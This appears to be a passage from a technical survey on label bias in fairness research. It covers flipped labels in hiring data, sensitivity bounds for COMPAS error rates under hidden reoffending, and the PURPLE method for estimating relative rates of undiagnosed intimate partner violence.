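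Demographic parity requires the classifier to accept the same share of each group, regardless of the labels. Blum and Stangl reject it for every form of bias they study, but their worked example covers only people missing from the data. In that example, half of each group is qualified, qualified people can be identified from the features, and half of group B's qualified members are missing. The best classifier then accepts half of group A but only a third of the group B members in the data, which violates demographic parity.

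Flipping labels doesn't remove anyone from the data. In the hiring example, the best classifier accepts 25% of each group before and after the flips, so it satisfies demographic parity. Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, derive the exact condition under which training with demographic parity recovers the best classifier. When nobody is missing, that condition reduces to the one for equal opportunity. So demographic parity works when flips are the only bias, because its failures come from missing people.

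Liao and Naghizadeh reach a compatible result without assuming equal base rates. In their model, a firm accepts everyone whose score exceeds a threshold, which can differ by group. If the firm trains on records with flipped positives in the disadvantaged group, a rule that satisfies demographic parity or equal opportunity on those records also satisfies it on the true labels. The same does not hold for equal false positive rates or equalized odds. The result does not show whether the fair rule is also the most accurate one.

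### Relaxing the model, and finite data

Sharma and Deshpande's first extension of the theorem lets the irreducible error vary from person to person, provided that it stays below some limit under one half and the base rates remain equal. The two inequalities still guarantee recovery, with that limit in place of η. Sharma and Deshpande also prove that the inequalities are necessary when the error is the same for everyone.

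A further extension allows any distribution of people and any family of classifiers, such as all linear rules. In exchange, the best classifier in the family must be robust. Sharma and Deshpande call a classifier ε-robust if it remains the most accurate in its family when each person's true-label probability q changes to

(P × q + Q) ÷ (R × q + 1),

where P is within ε of 1, Q and R are within ε of 0, and the change preserves the order of people's probabilities. Recovery then requires the bias to be small relative to ε. For flips alone, their conditions simplify to

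r × ρ₊ ≤ ε.

If group B is 30% of the data and the labeller misses half of its positives, ε must be at least 0.15. This is demanding because one permitted change multiplies every probability by 0.85, which would push anyone between 50% and 59% below one half. If the family contains every possible rule, the best classifier can be robust only if nobody falls in that interval, and the analyst can't check this in group B without the true probabilities. The theorem also still assumes that base rates are equal and that the best classifier satisfies equal opportunity on the true labels.

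All of these results assume unlimited data. In *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) simulated missing positives with 20% of people in group B and an irreducible error of 40%. They trained a model with only seven parameters under equalized odds, which the theory allows for this bias, and measured how often its predictions matched the best classifier's.

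| Training cases | Average agreement with the best classifier |
|---|---|
| 300 | 83.7% |
| 3,000 | 94.2% |
| 30,000 | 98.2% |

With 3,000 cases, the fairness constraint made things worse when 20% or fewer of group B's positives were missing. With 300 cases and 90% of those positives missing, the constrained model agreed with the best classifier on only 64% of group B. A firm with a few hundred past applicants, or with mildly biased records, might do better without the constraint.

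Unequal base rates did far more damage than small samples. Akpinar and colleagues ran a test with 30,000 training cases and 40% of group B's positives missing, in which the best classifier accepted 80% of group A and 50% of group B. The constrained model agreed with the best classifier on only 42% of group B, worse than a coin toss. Flipping labels at different rates in the two groups also lowered agreement, as expected from the argument against equalized odds.

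### Assuming that the biased labels are as close to the truth as possible

A fixed ρ₊ implies that the labeller overlooks an outstanding applicant as often as a borderline one. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, start from a labeller who tries to be accurate but is biased. They assume that the true labels satisfy some fairness criterion, such as equal base rates, and that the recorded labelling is the closest to the truth of all those with the observed amount of bias. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

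It follows that the bias multiplies everyone's odds of a positive record by the same factor within a group. In the hiring example, if group A's records are correct, the factor that takes group B from 30% to 15% is about 0.14. The two models then predict different records:

| Group B | Truly qualified | Positive records, fixed flip rate | Positive records, closest labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong-looking | 90% | 45% | 55% |
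| Others | 10% | 5% | 1.5% |
| All | 30% | 15% | 15% |

Under the closest-labels assumption, if these are all missed positives, the labeller misses 38% of qualified people who look strong and 85% of those who don't. The corruption depends on the features, so no single transition matrix describes group B. Someone certain to be qualified would always get a positive record, so an anchor point would show no bias.

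The factor is easy to reverse with weights. For demographic parity, Jiang and Nachum find them by trial and adjustment:

1. Train a classifier on the records with equal weights.
2. Compare each group's rate of positive predictions with the overall rate.
3. If a group's rate is too low, raise the weight of its positive records and lower that of its negative ones.
4. Retrain, and repeat until the rates match.

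They prove that training on the biased records with the right weights is equivalent to training on the true labels, though with a somewhat different mix of people. The method changes no labels, which they consider an advantage because a court could regard training on altered labels as training on falsified data.

If the labeller flips positives at a fixed rate, this method gets the probabilities wrong. In the hiring example, it would choose a weight of about 3.5 and give the strong-looking applicants a probability of 74% instead of 90%, and the others 15% instead of 10%. The decisions would still be right in this example. The method also raises group B's base rate to match group A's whether or not the gap is real, so any error in the assumed base rates carries over directly.

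Jiang and Nachum tested the method on images of handwritten digits after changing a random 20% of the training labels to "2". They required the classifier to predict a 2 for 10% of images, the true share. Its accuracy on correct labels was 96.2%, compared with 88.2% without correction and 97.9% for a classifier trained on correct labels. The result is encouraging, particularly because random flips don't follow the method's assumption. But the constraint used the true base rate, which an analyst of hiring records lacks.

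Their tests on real data give less evidence about whether the method recovers the true labels, because those datasets contain only the recorded labels. On census records used to predict income, the method cut the demographic-parity gap from 0.117 to 0.004 and raised the error rate from 14.2% to 16.5%. The extra errors could be corrections of biased labels or real mistakes.

### Could equal groups have produced these records?

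Assuming that the groups' true base rates are equal has consequences for the records. Favier and colleagues use these consequences to test whether label flips could have produced a dataset from a "fair world", in which the base rates are equal. The flips may go in either direction, at rates that depend only on the group and the true label.

The test starts from the range of base rates that each group's records allow when the group has its own pair of flip rates. As in the earlier two-group example, this range follows from the group's floor and ceiling. Some common base rate and some flip rates reproduce the records exactly if and only if the groups' ranges overlap.

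Favier and colleagues illustrate this with two invented datasets of job candidates, who differ in sex and highest degree. In the first, all men with a doctorate have positive records and all men with only a bachelor's degree have negative ones, so the men's base rate can only be the recorded 71%. The women's can be anywhere from 27% to 41%, so the dataset fails because the two rates can't be equal. In the second, no degree makes a record certain for either sex. The men's base rate can be 33–83% and the women's 17–67%, so the dataset passes, and any common rate from 33% to 67% fits.

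Passing the test does not determine the flip rates. In the second dataset, 56% of men and 44% of women have positive records. If men and women are equally qualified, the labeller either missed 20% of qualified women, if the men's records are correct, or wrongly passed 20% of unqualified men, if the women's are. The records also fit a real difference in merit with no flips. Favier and colleagues conclude that nobody can choose among the possible flip rates without prior information.

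The verdict also depends on how a fair world is defined. Under the alternative that Favier and colleagues call "We're All Equal", people with the same features have the same chance of being qualified regardless of group, but base rates can differ. This reverses the results for the two datasets. In the first, women's recorded rate is two-thirds of men's at every degree level, as it would be if the labeller had missed a third of the qualified women. Correcting for this puts women's base rate at 41%, still far below men's 71%. The second dataset fails because men and women have the same recorded rates with a bachelor's degree or a doctorate but not with a master's.

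The test requires the exact probability of a positive record for every kind of person, which Favier and colleagues acknowledge nobody has in practice. If an overconfident model estimates these probabilities, a dataset that should pass could fail. The test is also strict when the features are very informative. If each group contains some people who are certain to have a positive record and others who are certain to have a negative one, each group's range shrinks to its recorded rate, so the dataset fails if those rates differ at all.

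In the earlier two-group example, with ceilings of 1.00 for group A and 0.50 for group B, the base rate can be 26.3–30% in group A and 10.5–30% in group B. The groups could therefore have the same base rate, which would have to lie between 26.3% and 30%. Assuming equal base rates puts ρ₊ in group B between 0.43 and 0.50 even if flips run in both directions, and adding the assumption of one-sided flips narrows it to 0.50. Assuming only one-sided flips would leave ρ₊ anywhere from 0 to 0.50, so nearly all of the precision in this example comes from assuming equal base rates.

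## Arrests and offences: bounds for the COMPAS risk score

If two groups have equal base rates, comparing their records shows how many positives are missing from one group, but not who they are. In hiring, Blum and Stangl assume that the labeller is equally likely to overlook any qualified applicant in a group, so the missing people resemble the recorded ones. Arrests don't fit this assumption, because the chance that an offence leads to an arrest varies with the type of offence, the place and the police force. An analyst can still ask how much hidden offending would overturn a conclusion about fairness.

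COMPAS is the best-known test case. Researchers can check its predictions of reoffending only against rearrests.

### The 2016 dispute

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested again within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats scores of 5 to 10 as high risk. Its tables give the following rates.

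| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate: high score among people with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: low score among people with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| Predictive value: new arrest among people with a high score | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the error rates that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. ProPublica's critics, including Northpointe, which developed the score, replied that a high score should mean the same thing for everyone, and that the predictive values were similar. Other researchers then proved that a score cannot equalise both the error rates and the predictive values when the groups' rearrest rates differ.

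Fogliato and colleagues describe a common interpretation of that proof, that the gap in error rates results from the different rearrest rates and might disappear if those rates were equal. They tested this by asking what the error rates would be if white defendants reoffended as often as Black defendants but were caught less often.

### From the recorded table to the true one

For simplicity, Fogliato and colleagues assume that label flips are one-sided (ρ₋ = 0) and that the records of Black defendants are correct. They let the missed-positive rate for white defendants depend on any feature.

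The analyst supplies one number, α, the share of all white defendants who reoffend without a new arrest. It equals the white base rate times the average missed-positive rate. Because α is unknown, the analyst does a sensitivity analysis, trying a range of values and looking for the point at which a conclusion changes.

Let α₀ be the part of α with low scores and α₁ the part with high scores. The recorded table for white defendants, as shares of the group, is:

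| Recorded | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest | a = 0.464 | b = 0.142 |
| New arrest | c = 0.188 | d = 0.206 |

Hidden reoffenders belong in the bottom row, but they stay in the same column because their scores don't change. The true table is therefore:

| True | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| No new offence | a − α₀ | b − α₁ |
| New offence | c + α₀ | d + α₁ |

The true measures follow directly:

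- false positive rate = (b − α₁) ÷ (a + b − α)
- false negative rate = (c + α₀) ÷ (c + d + α)
- predictive value = (d + α₁) ÷ (b + d)

Choosing α fixes all three denominators, so the only unknown is how the hidden reoffenders are split between low and high scores. Each measure reaches its bounds when they all have high scores or all have low scores.

| | All hidden reoffenders score high | All hidden reoffenders score low |
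|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | (b − α) ÷ (a + b − α) | b ÷ (a + b − α) |
| False negative rate | c ÷ (c + d + α) | (c + α) ÷ (c + d + α) |
| Predictive value | (d + α) ÷ (b + d) | d ÷ (b + d) |

These limits are exact as long as α is no larger than a or b. With α = 0.12, the white reoffence rate would rise from 39% to 51%, which matches the recorded rate for Black defendants, and 23% of white reoffenders would be missing from the records. The false positive rate would lie between 5% (0.022 ÷ 0.486) and 29% (0.142 ÷ 0.486), and the false negative rate between 37% (0.188 ÷ 0.514) and 60% (0.308 ÷ 0.514).

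| | White, recorded | White, true range at α = 0.12 | Black, assumed correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 23% | 5–29% | 45% |
| False negative rate | 48% | 37–60% | 28% |
| Predictive value | 59% | 59–94% | 63% |

### Which gaps survive

Equal reoffence rates would not remove either gap in error rates. The white false positive rate is well below 45% even at the top of its range, and the white false negative rate is above 28% even at the bottom of its range.

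Larger values of α change little. The white false negative rate is lowest, at 461 ÷ 1,315 = 35%, if all 349 white defendants with a high score and no new arrest reoffended and none with a low score did so undetected. Under these assumptions, therefore, no amount of hidden offending closes the false negative gap. The false positive gap would close only if α reached 0.29 and every hidden reoffender had a low score, which would put the white reoffence rate at 68%, compared with 51% for Black defendants.

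The two gaps also cannot both be smaller than they appear. The false positive gap is smaller only if fewer than 23% of the hidden reoffenders have high scores, and the false negative gap is smaller only if more than 52% do. Between 23% and 52%, both gaps are wider than they appear. Fogliato and colleagues consider it unlikely that hidden reoffenders score higher than those with a new arrest. If they do not score higher, the false negative gap is at least as wide as it appears.

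The predictive values are much more sensitive to hidden reoffending. If 33 of the 349 white defendants with a high score and no new arrest had reoffended, the white predictive value would match the Black one. If more than 33 had, a high score would indicate a greater risk of reoffending for a white defendant than for a Black one. So hidden white reoffending does not overturn ProPublica's main finding, but it could undermine the defence that a high score means the same thing for everyone.

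*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how ProPublica built its dataset that inflated the overall rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake also affects the predictive values but barely changes the error rates.

The ends of each range are extreme cases. In simulations where the chance of getting caught rose or fell steadily with the risk of reoffending, Fogliato and colleagues found that the hidden reoffenders always included people with both low and high scores. If hidden white reoffenders had the same scores as recorded ones, the false negative rate would stay at 48%, the false positive rate would fall to 16% and the predictive value would rise to 77%.

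That scenario requires a single missed-positive rate for all white defendants. Fogliato and colleagues tried to estimate this rate for each group with several types of model and two of Elkan and Noto's estimators. The estimator based on the highest score gave 12–18% for white defendants and 7–12% for Black defendants, while the one based on the average score over recorded positives gave 54–55% and 42–44%. Fogliato and colleagues attribute the higher rates for white defendants to poor models and to assumptions that are unlikely to hold. For example, the average is reliable only if a defendant's features determine whether they reoffend.

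### Calibration, and the Pennsylvania scores

A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score reoffend at the same rate regardless of group. COMPAS appeared calibrated when measured by rearrest, but it might not be for reoffence. Using a regression test of calibration, Fogliato and colleagues found that COMPAS could fail with α at 0.04, depending on which white defendants were the hidden reoffenders, and that with α at 0.07 it could fail regardless of which ones they were.

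A test that compares the groups separately at each score level was even more sensitive. COMPAS would fail it with only 20 hidden reoffenders if they all had a score of 8, or with 30 if there was a limit on how many could be hidden at any one level. In these cases the score would understate the risk of white defendants relative to Black defendants.

Hidden offending also leaves the score's overall accuracy uncertain. The usual measure is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender scores higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, and 50% is no better than guessing. For rearrest, this chance is about 69% in both groups. For actual reoffending, with α at 0.12, it could be from 51% to 84% among white defendants.

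Pennsylvania's sentencing commission reported the opposite problem with its own risk tool, which appeared to overestimate the risk of white offenders. Fogliato and colleagues had no access to the tool, so they built a score from the commission's records of people sentenced in 2004–2006, and it also appeared to overestimate white offenders' risk. But α = 0.03 was enough for the score to pass the regression test. It would also pass the level-by-level test if 1,001 of the 31,607 white offenders had reoffended without being arrested, which would be 6.9% of white reoffenders.

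Nearly nine in ten of those 1,001 people would have to be in the top five of the ten score levels. The result shows that a small difference in the chance of arrest could explain the whole bias, but not that it does. If α were above 0.13, the score might underestimate white offenders' risk. Lowering white offenders' scores to match their arrests could therefore make the predictions of reoffending worse, and would widen the difference in outcomes between the groups.

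Fogliato and colleagues also tested two methods that train a classifier to satisfy equal opportunity on the COMPAS records. When α was above 0.08, some arrangements of hidden reoffenders gave these classifiers equal true error rates across the groups. No arrangement did this for an ordinary regression model, or for COMPAS itself with a higher cutoff, at any α up to 0.2.

### When the arrest is wrong

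Assuming one-sided flips rules out false arrests, which do occur. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that wrongful arrests may be a considerable share of all arrests, even for the most serious offences, but the study had no data on which arrests were wrongful. Police may also arrest someone on a pretext, without evidence of a new offence.

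Clerical mistakes have the same effect. ProPublica matched scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases. A wrong match can attribute somebody else's arrest to a defendant.

Someone falsely arrested is in the bottom row of the recorded table but belongs in the top row of the true one. Suppose that 5% of Black defendants had a new arrest but had not reoffended. Their true error rates would then be 41–50% for false positives and 20–31% for false negatives, and their predictive value would be 54–63%. If white defendants' records were correct, the gaps in error rates would remain, but the predictive value for Black defendants could fall below the 59% for white defendants. A high score would then overstate Black defendants' risk relative to white defendants'.

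In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) built a general tool that computes such ranges for a chosen set of assumptions, and it reproduced the COMPAS bounds. When they reversed the one-sided assumption, so that every reoffender has a record and all errors are false records, the ranges changed considerably. They call the reversed assumption less realistic for COMPAS but think it could suit other settings.

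They also assumed that, among people in the same group with the same true label, errors in the record are unrelated to the score. The data then identify the false negative rate if only true positives flip, as in the earlier result on recall, and the false positive rate if only true negatives flip. Fawkes and colleagues warn that unrealistic assumptions of this kind give "a false sense of security", and recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible, then checking which added ones drive the result.

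### When both groups have hidden reoffenders

Fogliato and colleagues call the assumption that Black defendants' records are correct a simplification, and say that α can also stand for the extra hidden offending among white defendants. The bounds do not need the assumption, because each group's bounds depend only on its own records and hidden reoffenders. But the researchers concede that, without it, determining which group has the higher false negative rate requires explicit limits on hidden offending in both groups.

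This matters more than their description of it as a simplification suggests. With α at 0.12 in both groups, the ranges overlap:

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 5–29% | 27–60% |
| False negative rate | 37–60% | 23–42% |

Either gap could therefore disappear or reverse. For the false positive gap to disappear, almost all hidden white reoffenders would need to have low scores and almost all hidden Black reoffenders high ones. The false negative gap would disappear under roughly the opposite pattern. Both patterns seem far-fetched, but the records don't rule them out.

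### How often an offence leads to an arrest

Evidence on violent crime contradicts the assumption that the police catch every Black reoffender. Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records*, combined US police records with a national survey that asks people about crimes against them and whether the police knew. They used the survey to estimate how likely the police were to learn of each kind of crime, then weighted the crimes in the police records accordingly, so that a crime with a 50% chance counted as two.

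| Violent crimes with one offender | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Known to the police | 44% | 48% |
| Arrest, if known to the police | 49% | 37% |
| Arrest, all crimes | 21% | 17% |

The figures in the last row have standard errors of 7 and 5 points, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance. After adjustment for the characteristics of the crime, a clear gap remained only for robbery, where white offenders were more likely to be arrested.

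These rates are per crime, whereas the COMPAS label covers a person over two years. Someone who commits five offences, each with an independent 20% chance of arrest, has a 67% chance of at least one arrest. The missed-positive rate for people is therefore lower than the rate for crimes, but it is very unlikely to be zero for either group.

Arrest rates also vary widely by place. In the study of police records from 16 states, Fogliato and colleagues (2021) found that 26% of simple assaults known to the police in Memphis led to an arrest, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. Black and white offenders had similar arrest rates within each area, but 89% of the offenders in Memphis were Black, compared with 57% in and around Nashville. Much of the racial gap in Tennessee's arrest rates therefore came from where the offences took place.

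Policing can also distort a score's inputs. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) considers two people with the same arrest record, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer offences, because each one was more likely to lead to an arrest. A model that includes neighbourhood will correctly predict more arrests for that person, but may wrongly rank them as more likely to offend. Leaving neighbourhood out therefore gives better predictions of offending when it has little effect on behaviour. The researchers applied this argument to 25,918 people with felony arrests, but had to simulate reoffending because no dataset records it.

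Self-reports are the main alternative to police records, and they generally suggest that arrests are a poor guide to offending:

- Weaver, Papachristos and Zanger-Tishler (2019), in *The Great Decoupling*, compared two generations in US national surveys that began in 1979 and 1997. They describe a disconnection between the offences people reported and their experience of arrest.
- *Longitudinal predictors of weapon involvement in middle adolescence*, a British study, found no evidence that ethnic minority teenagers reported different rates of weapon involvement from white teenagers, although official statistics show higher crime rates among minorities.

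But self-reports also contain errors. Kirk (2006) compared young people's accounts of their arrests with official records. Many reported an arrest that was not in the records, and many with a recorded arrest did not report it.

It is therefore unclear which group has more hidden reoffenders. The surveys cited by Fogliato and colleagues suggest that white people have more for drug offences, while for violent crime the difference is small and may be in the opposite direction. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that COMPAS is unbiased as a measure of rearrest but biased as a measure of reoffence. This is plausible for drug crime, but COMPAS's general score covers any new misdemeanour or felony, so the overall bias depends on the mix of offences.

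One way to avoid the problem is to predict an outcome that depends less on policing, such as whether a defendant fails to appear in court. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, places more confidence in studies of such outcomes.

### Bounds when there is no outcome at all

A related problem, called selective labels, arises when a judge detains a defendant, because nobody can observe whether that person would have reoffended if released. The outcome is missing from the data, whereas a released defendant who reoffends without being arrested is wrongly recorded as not reoffending.

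*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies the trade-off between fairness and accuracy in this setting. If judges use information missing from the dataset, the data give only a range for the best achievable trade-offs. The range shrinks to a single answer if release depends only on recorded features and every kind of defendant has some chance of release. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) derives sufficient conditions for keeping the true gap between groups below a chosen limit, even though the analyst sees outcomes only for selected people.

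Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, also compute ranges for COMPAS, but for a causal question rather than for hidden offences. They ask how a defendant's score would have differed if the defendant's race, age or sex had been different.

Missing outcomes and wrong labels can occur together, and their effects combine. When Fawkes and colleagues allowed up to 5% of labels in a census dataset to be wrong and up to 5% of people to be missing, the gap in error rates between the groups could reach its theoretical maximum, even though the classifier had been trained to equalise those rates. Across 14 standard datasets, demographic parity was the most robust measure, because it does not use the labels, and predictive values were the most fragile, as they are for COMPAS.

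## Undiagnosed partner violence: comparing groups without knowing the true rates

The COMPAS bounds are wide because nobody knows how many offences go unrecorded in either group. Doctors face a similar problem with intimate partner violence, which is physical, sexual, psychological or economic abuse by a current or former partner. Emergency departments have screening tools for it but use them inconsistently, according to *A Novel Technique to Identify Intimate Partner Violence in a Hospital Setting*. *Can men's violence reporting behavior be improved?* adds that some women conceal the violence because they fear abandonment or losing custody of their children.

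A health service deciding where to send help may only need to know how many times more common partner violence is in one group than in another. Under certain assumptions, the records determine this ratio even though they don't determine the true rate in either group.

### Positive and unlabeled data

Positive-unlabeled learning methods are built for one-sided flips. They take positive records as correct and treat all other records as unlabeled. Bekker and Davis give two examples from outside medicine. Someone who clicks on an advertisement is presumably interested, but someone who doesn't click may be interested too. A database of facts lists true statements, but statements missing from it may also be true.

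Such data can come from a single sample, as with hospital records, where some patients have a diagnosis. Other studies combine a list of known positives with a separate sample of the population. The share of positives in the combined data then depends on how many positives the researchers collected, so it can't serve as a recorded rate. The argument below assumes a single sample.

### Why the ratio is identified

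Shanmugam, Hou and Pierson (2024), in *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence*, present a method called PURPLE for estimating relative prevalence, which is one group's base rate divided by another's. Call 1 − ρ₊ the diagnosis rate, the share of true cases that have a diagnosis on record. PURPLE makes three assumptions:

1. **No false diagnoses.** Everyone with a diagnosis is a true case.
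2. **A constant diagnosis rate within each group.** Doctors may diagnose 60% of cases in one group and 30% in another, but within a group every true case has the same chance of a diagnosis.
3. **The same link from symptoms to violence.** Two patients with the same symptoms are equally likely to be true cases, whichever group they belong to.

The last assumption replaces anchor points, which are hard to find here because almost no set of symptoms makes partner violence certain. It is weaker than Blum and Stangl's assumption of equal base rates in hiring, because it allows symptoms that suggest violence to be more common in one group than another.

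Under these assumptions, a patient's observed-label probability is the group's diagnosis rate times the true-label probability for the patient's symptoms. The ratio follows in three steps:

1. Compare patients with the same symptoms in groups A and B. Their true-label probabilities are equal and cancel, so A's observed rate divided by B's equals A's diagnosis rate divided by B's.
2. Average over everyone in a group. The recorded rate is the diagnosis rate times the base rate.
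3. Divide one group's recorded rate by the other's, and then by the ratio from step 1. What remains is the ratio of the base rates.

Here is an example with one symptom. The rates are invented, and far higher than real ones, to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Group A | Group B | A ÷ B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed, among patients with the symptom | 45% | 22.5% | 2 |
| Diagnosed, among patients without it | 9% | 4.5% | 2 |
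| Share of patients with the symptom | 20% | 50% | |
| Diagnosed, all patients | 16.2% | 13.5% | 1.2 |

Recorded violence is 1.2 times as common in group A as in group B. But among patients with the same symptoms, those in group A are twice as likely to have a diagnosis, so doctors must detect cases there at twice the rate. The true rate of violence in group A is therefore 1.2 ÷ 2 = 0.6 times the rate in group B, although it is higher in the records.

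The base rates themselves remain unknown. Multiplying every true-label probability by some number and dividing both diagnosis rates by the same number leaves the records unchanged:

| True probability with / without the symptom | Diagnosis rate, A / B | Base rate, A | Base rate, B | A ÷ B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% / 9% | 100% / 50% | 16.2% | 27% | 0.6 |
| 75% / 15% | 60% / 30% | 27% | 45% | 0.6 |
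| 100% / 20% | 45% / 22.5% | 36% | 60% | 0.6 |

The outer rows are the limits, because neither a diagnosis rate nor a probability can exceed 100%. The assumption about symptoms therefore narrows the base rates a little. With one-sided flips and a separate rate for each group, but no link between the groups, B's base rate could be anywhere from 13.5% to 60%. Adding the assumption about symptoms raises the minimum to 27%, so doctors must be missing at least half of B's cases.

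### What drives the estimate

A shorter calculation gives the same ratio. In both groups, a patient with the symptom is five times as likely to have a diagnosis as one without it. If patients with the symptom score 5 and the others score 1, the average score is 1.8 in group A and 3 in group B, and 1.8 ÷ 3 is 0.6.

PURPLE works this way in practice. It fits a logistic curve for the true-label probability, shared by all groups, along with one diagnosis rate per group, and then divides the average fitted probability in A by the average in B. (The shape of a logistic curve could in principle reveal the base rates as well, as in the method of Zhang and colleagues. For a rare condition only the bottom of the curve matters, and there scaling all the probabilities up or down looks almost the same as shifting the curve.)

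The diagnoses only determine how much each symptom counts. If two groups had the same mix of symptoms, the method would return a ratio of 1 whatever their records showed about violence.

Symptoms must also be recorded accurately. Shanmugam and colleagues use the other diagnosis codes from the same visit as a proxy for symptoms. A doctor who overlooks violence in some group may also record fewer of that group's injuries, which would make its average score and estimated base rate too low.

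### The constant-ratio test

The assumptions have one consequence that can be checked against the records, which is that group A's observed rates must be the same multiple of group B's for every symptom. In the example, the multiple is 2 both with and without the symptom. If 9% of B's patients without the symptom had been diagnosed, the multiple would have been 2 with the symptom and 1 without it. At least one assumption would then be false, though we couldn't tell which from the records.

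With thousands of symptoms, nobody can compare the multiples one by one, so Shanmugam and colleagues suggest two indirect checks. The first compares PURPLE's predictions of who has a diagnosis with those of a model that allows each symptom to matter differently in each group. If the more flexible model predicts better on held-out patients, the assumptions are wrong. The second checks calibration in each group. For example, about 2% of the patients given a 2% chance of a diagnosis should have one.

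Neither check detects errors that keep the multiple constant. Each row below reproduces the observed rates in the example exactly, and PURPLE would return 0.6 for every row.

| What is true | Base rate, A | Base rate, B | True ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold, with diagnosis rates of 60% and 30% | 27% | 45% | 0.60 |
| Doctors detect half of the cases in both groups, but the same symptoms are twice as likely to mean violence in A | 32.4% | 27% | 1.20 |
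| Doctors detect 90% of cases with the symptom and 30% of those without it in A, and half as many in B | 34% | 40% | 0.85 |
| 4% of true negatives in A and 2% in B have a false diagnosis | 24.4% | 46% | 0.53 |

The second row matters most because it breaks the assumption that makes the ratio identifiable. Shanmugam and colleagues analyse the case where, for any given symptoms, patients in the group with the higher base rate are α times as likely to be true cases as patients in the other group, with α above 1. A higher diagnosis rate in that group would produce the same records. PURPLE treats the difference as one in diagnosis rates, so its estimated ratio is the true ratio divided by α. It therefore understates how much more common partner violence is in that group.

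From this they conclude that if PURPLE finds a group to be disproportionately affected, it really is, but that doesn't follow. In the second row, A has the higher base rate and α is 2, just as the proof requires, yet the estimate of 0.6 makes A look less affected than B. The estimate gets the direction right only if α is smaller than the true ratio, and the records don't contain α.

### Simulations and emergency visits

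Shanmugam and colleagues first tested PURPLE on simulated patients with five features each, 10,000 in one group and 20,000 in the other. They compared it with four other approaches, one of which treated the diagnoses as correct. Only PURPLE recovered the true ratio both when the features separated cases cleanly from non-cases and when they didn't.

They then took real hospital visits by Black and white patients and simulated who had the condition, based on the number of suspicious codes in each visit, and which of them were diagnosed. One version used head, neck and facial injuries, which earlier research links to partner violence. Some of the other methods gave ratios more than four times too high, while PURPLE stayed accurate. These tests show that the calculation works with thousands of sparse features, but not that its three assumptions hold for real patients, because the simulated patients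 satisfied them by design. In separate tests, the estimates got somewhat worse as the share of false diagnoses among the positive records rose to 20%, and slightly worse when the diagnosis rate varied with a feature.

The real application used emergency department visits by adult women. One dataset covers 293,297 visits to a single Boston-area hospital, and the other is a nationwide sample for 2019 with about 15.4 million visits after the same filtering. Each figure below compares a group with all other patients in the same dataset.

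| Group | Nationwide | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| On Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes | 2.44 | 2.65 |
| On Medicare, the public insurance mainly for people over 65 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| White | 0.82 | |
| Not legally married | | 1.48 |
| In central counties of large metropolitan areas | 1.18 | |
| In the poorest quarter of zip codes | 1.16 | |
| In the richest quarter of zip codes | 0.87 | |

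The results varied little across different splits of the data, with standard deviations of at most 0.07 nationwide and 0.31 in Boston. But these figures measure only the effect of the split, not the error from a false assumption. Both datasets passed the two checks.

The Medicaid figures are not quite a replication. In the Boston data the only known types of insurance are Medicaid and Medicare, so 2.65 compares those two groups, and 0.38 is its reciprocal. The comparison is also largely between younger and older women, and Shanmugam and colleagues note that the probability of partner violence given the same symptoms depends on age.

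The income result is the best argument for the correction. The raw diagnoses show no consistent trend with income, whereas the corrected rates fall as income rises, in line with earlier research. If the corrected rates are right, doctors are less likely to recognise partner violence in poorer women. The ratios apply to women who go to an emergency department, and women who never seek care could differ.

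The assumption of no false diagnoses is also questionable. In an earlier version of the study, Shanmugam and Pierson count the code "Adult physical abuse, suspected" as recorded partner violence, along with codes for abuse by a mother or father. A suspicion can be wrong, and doctors may suspect violence more readily in some groups than in others.

### When the diagnosis rate varies with the features

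A constant diagnosis rate within each group is hard to believe, because a broken jaw probably prompts more questions than a headache does. Bekker and Davis call the constant case "selected completely at random" and the case where the rate depends on the patient's features "selected at random".

In the second case, the records contain only the product of two unknown functions, the diagnosis rate and the true-label probability. Weng and Engelhard (2026) point out in *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* that a model can swap the two functions and fit the records just as well.

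The simulation included 4,000 patients. Half had a condition, and half of those were still undiagnosed when follow-up ended. Two features determined who had the condition, and two others determined how quickly it was diagnosed. The score below is the chance that a method ranks a random true case above a random non-case.

| How the method treats missing diagnoses | Score |
|---|---|
| As true negatives | 0.81 |
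| As positives missed at a constant rate | 0.83 |
| As positives missed at a rate that may depend on any feature | 0.57 |
| The same, but only on the two features that really matter | 0.90 |
| With the help of diagnosis times | 0.89 |
| Trained on the true labels | 0.90 |

The most flexible method did worse than ignoring underdiagnosis. When diagnosis didn't depend on the features, that method scored 0.24, well below chance, while nearly every other method reached 0.90. Specifying which features affect diagnosis was enough for the model to match one trained on the true labels.

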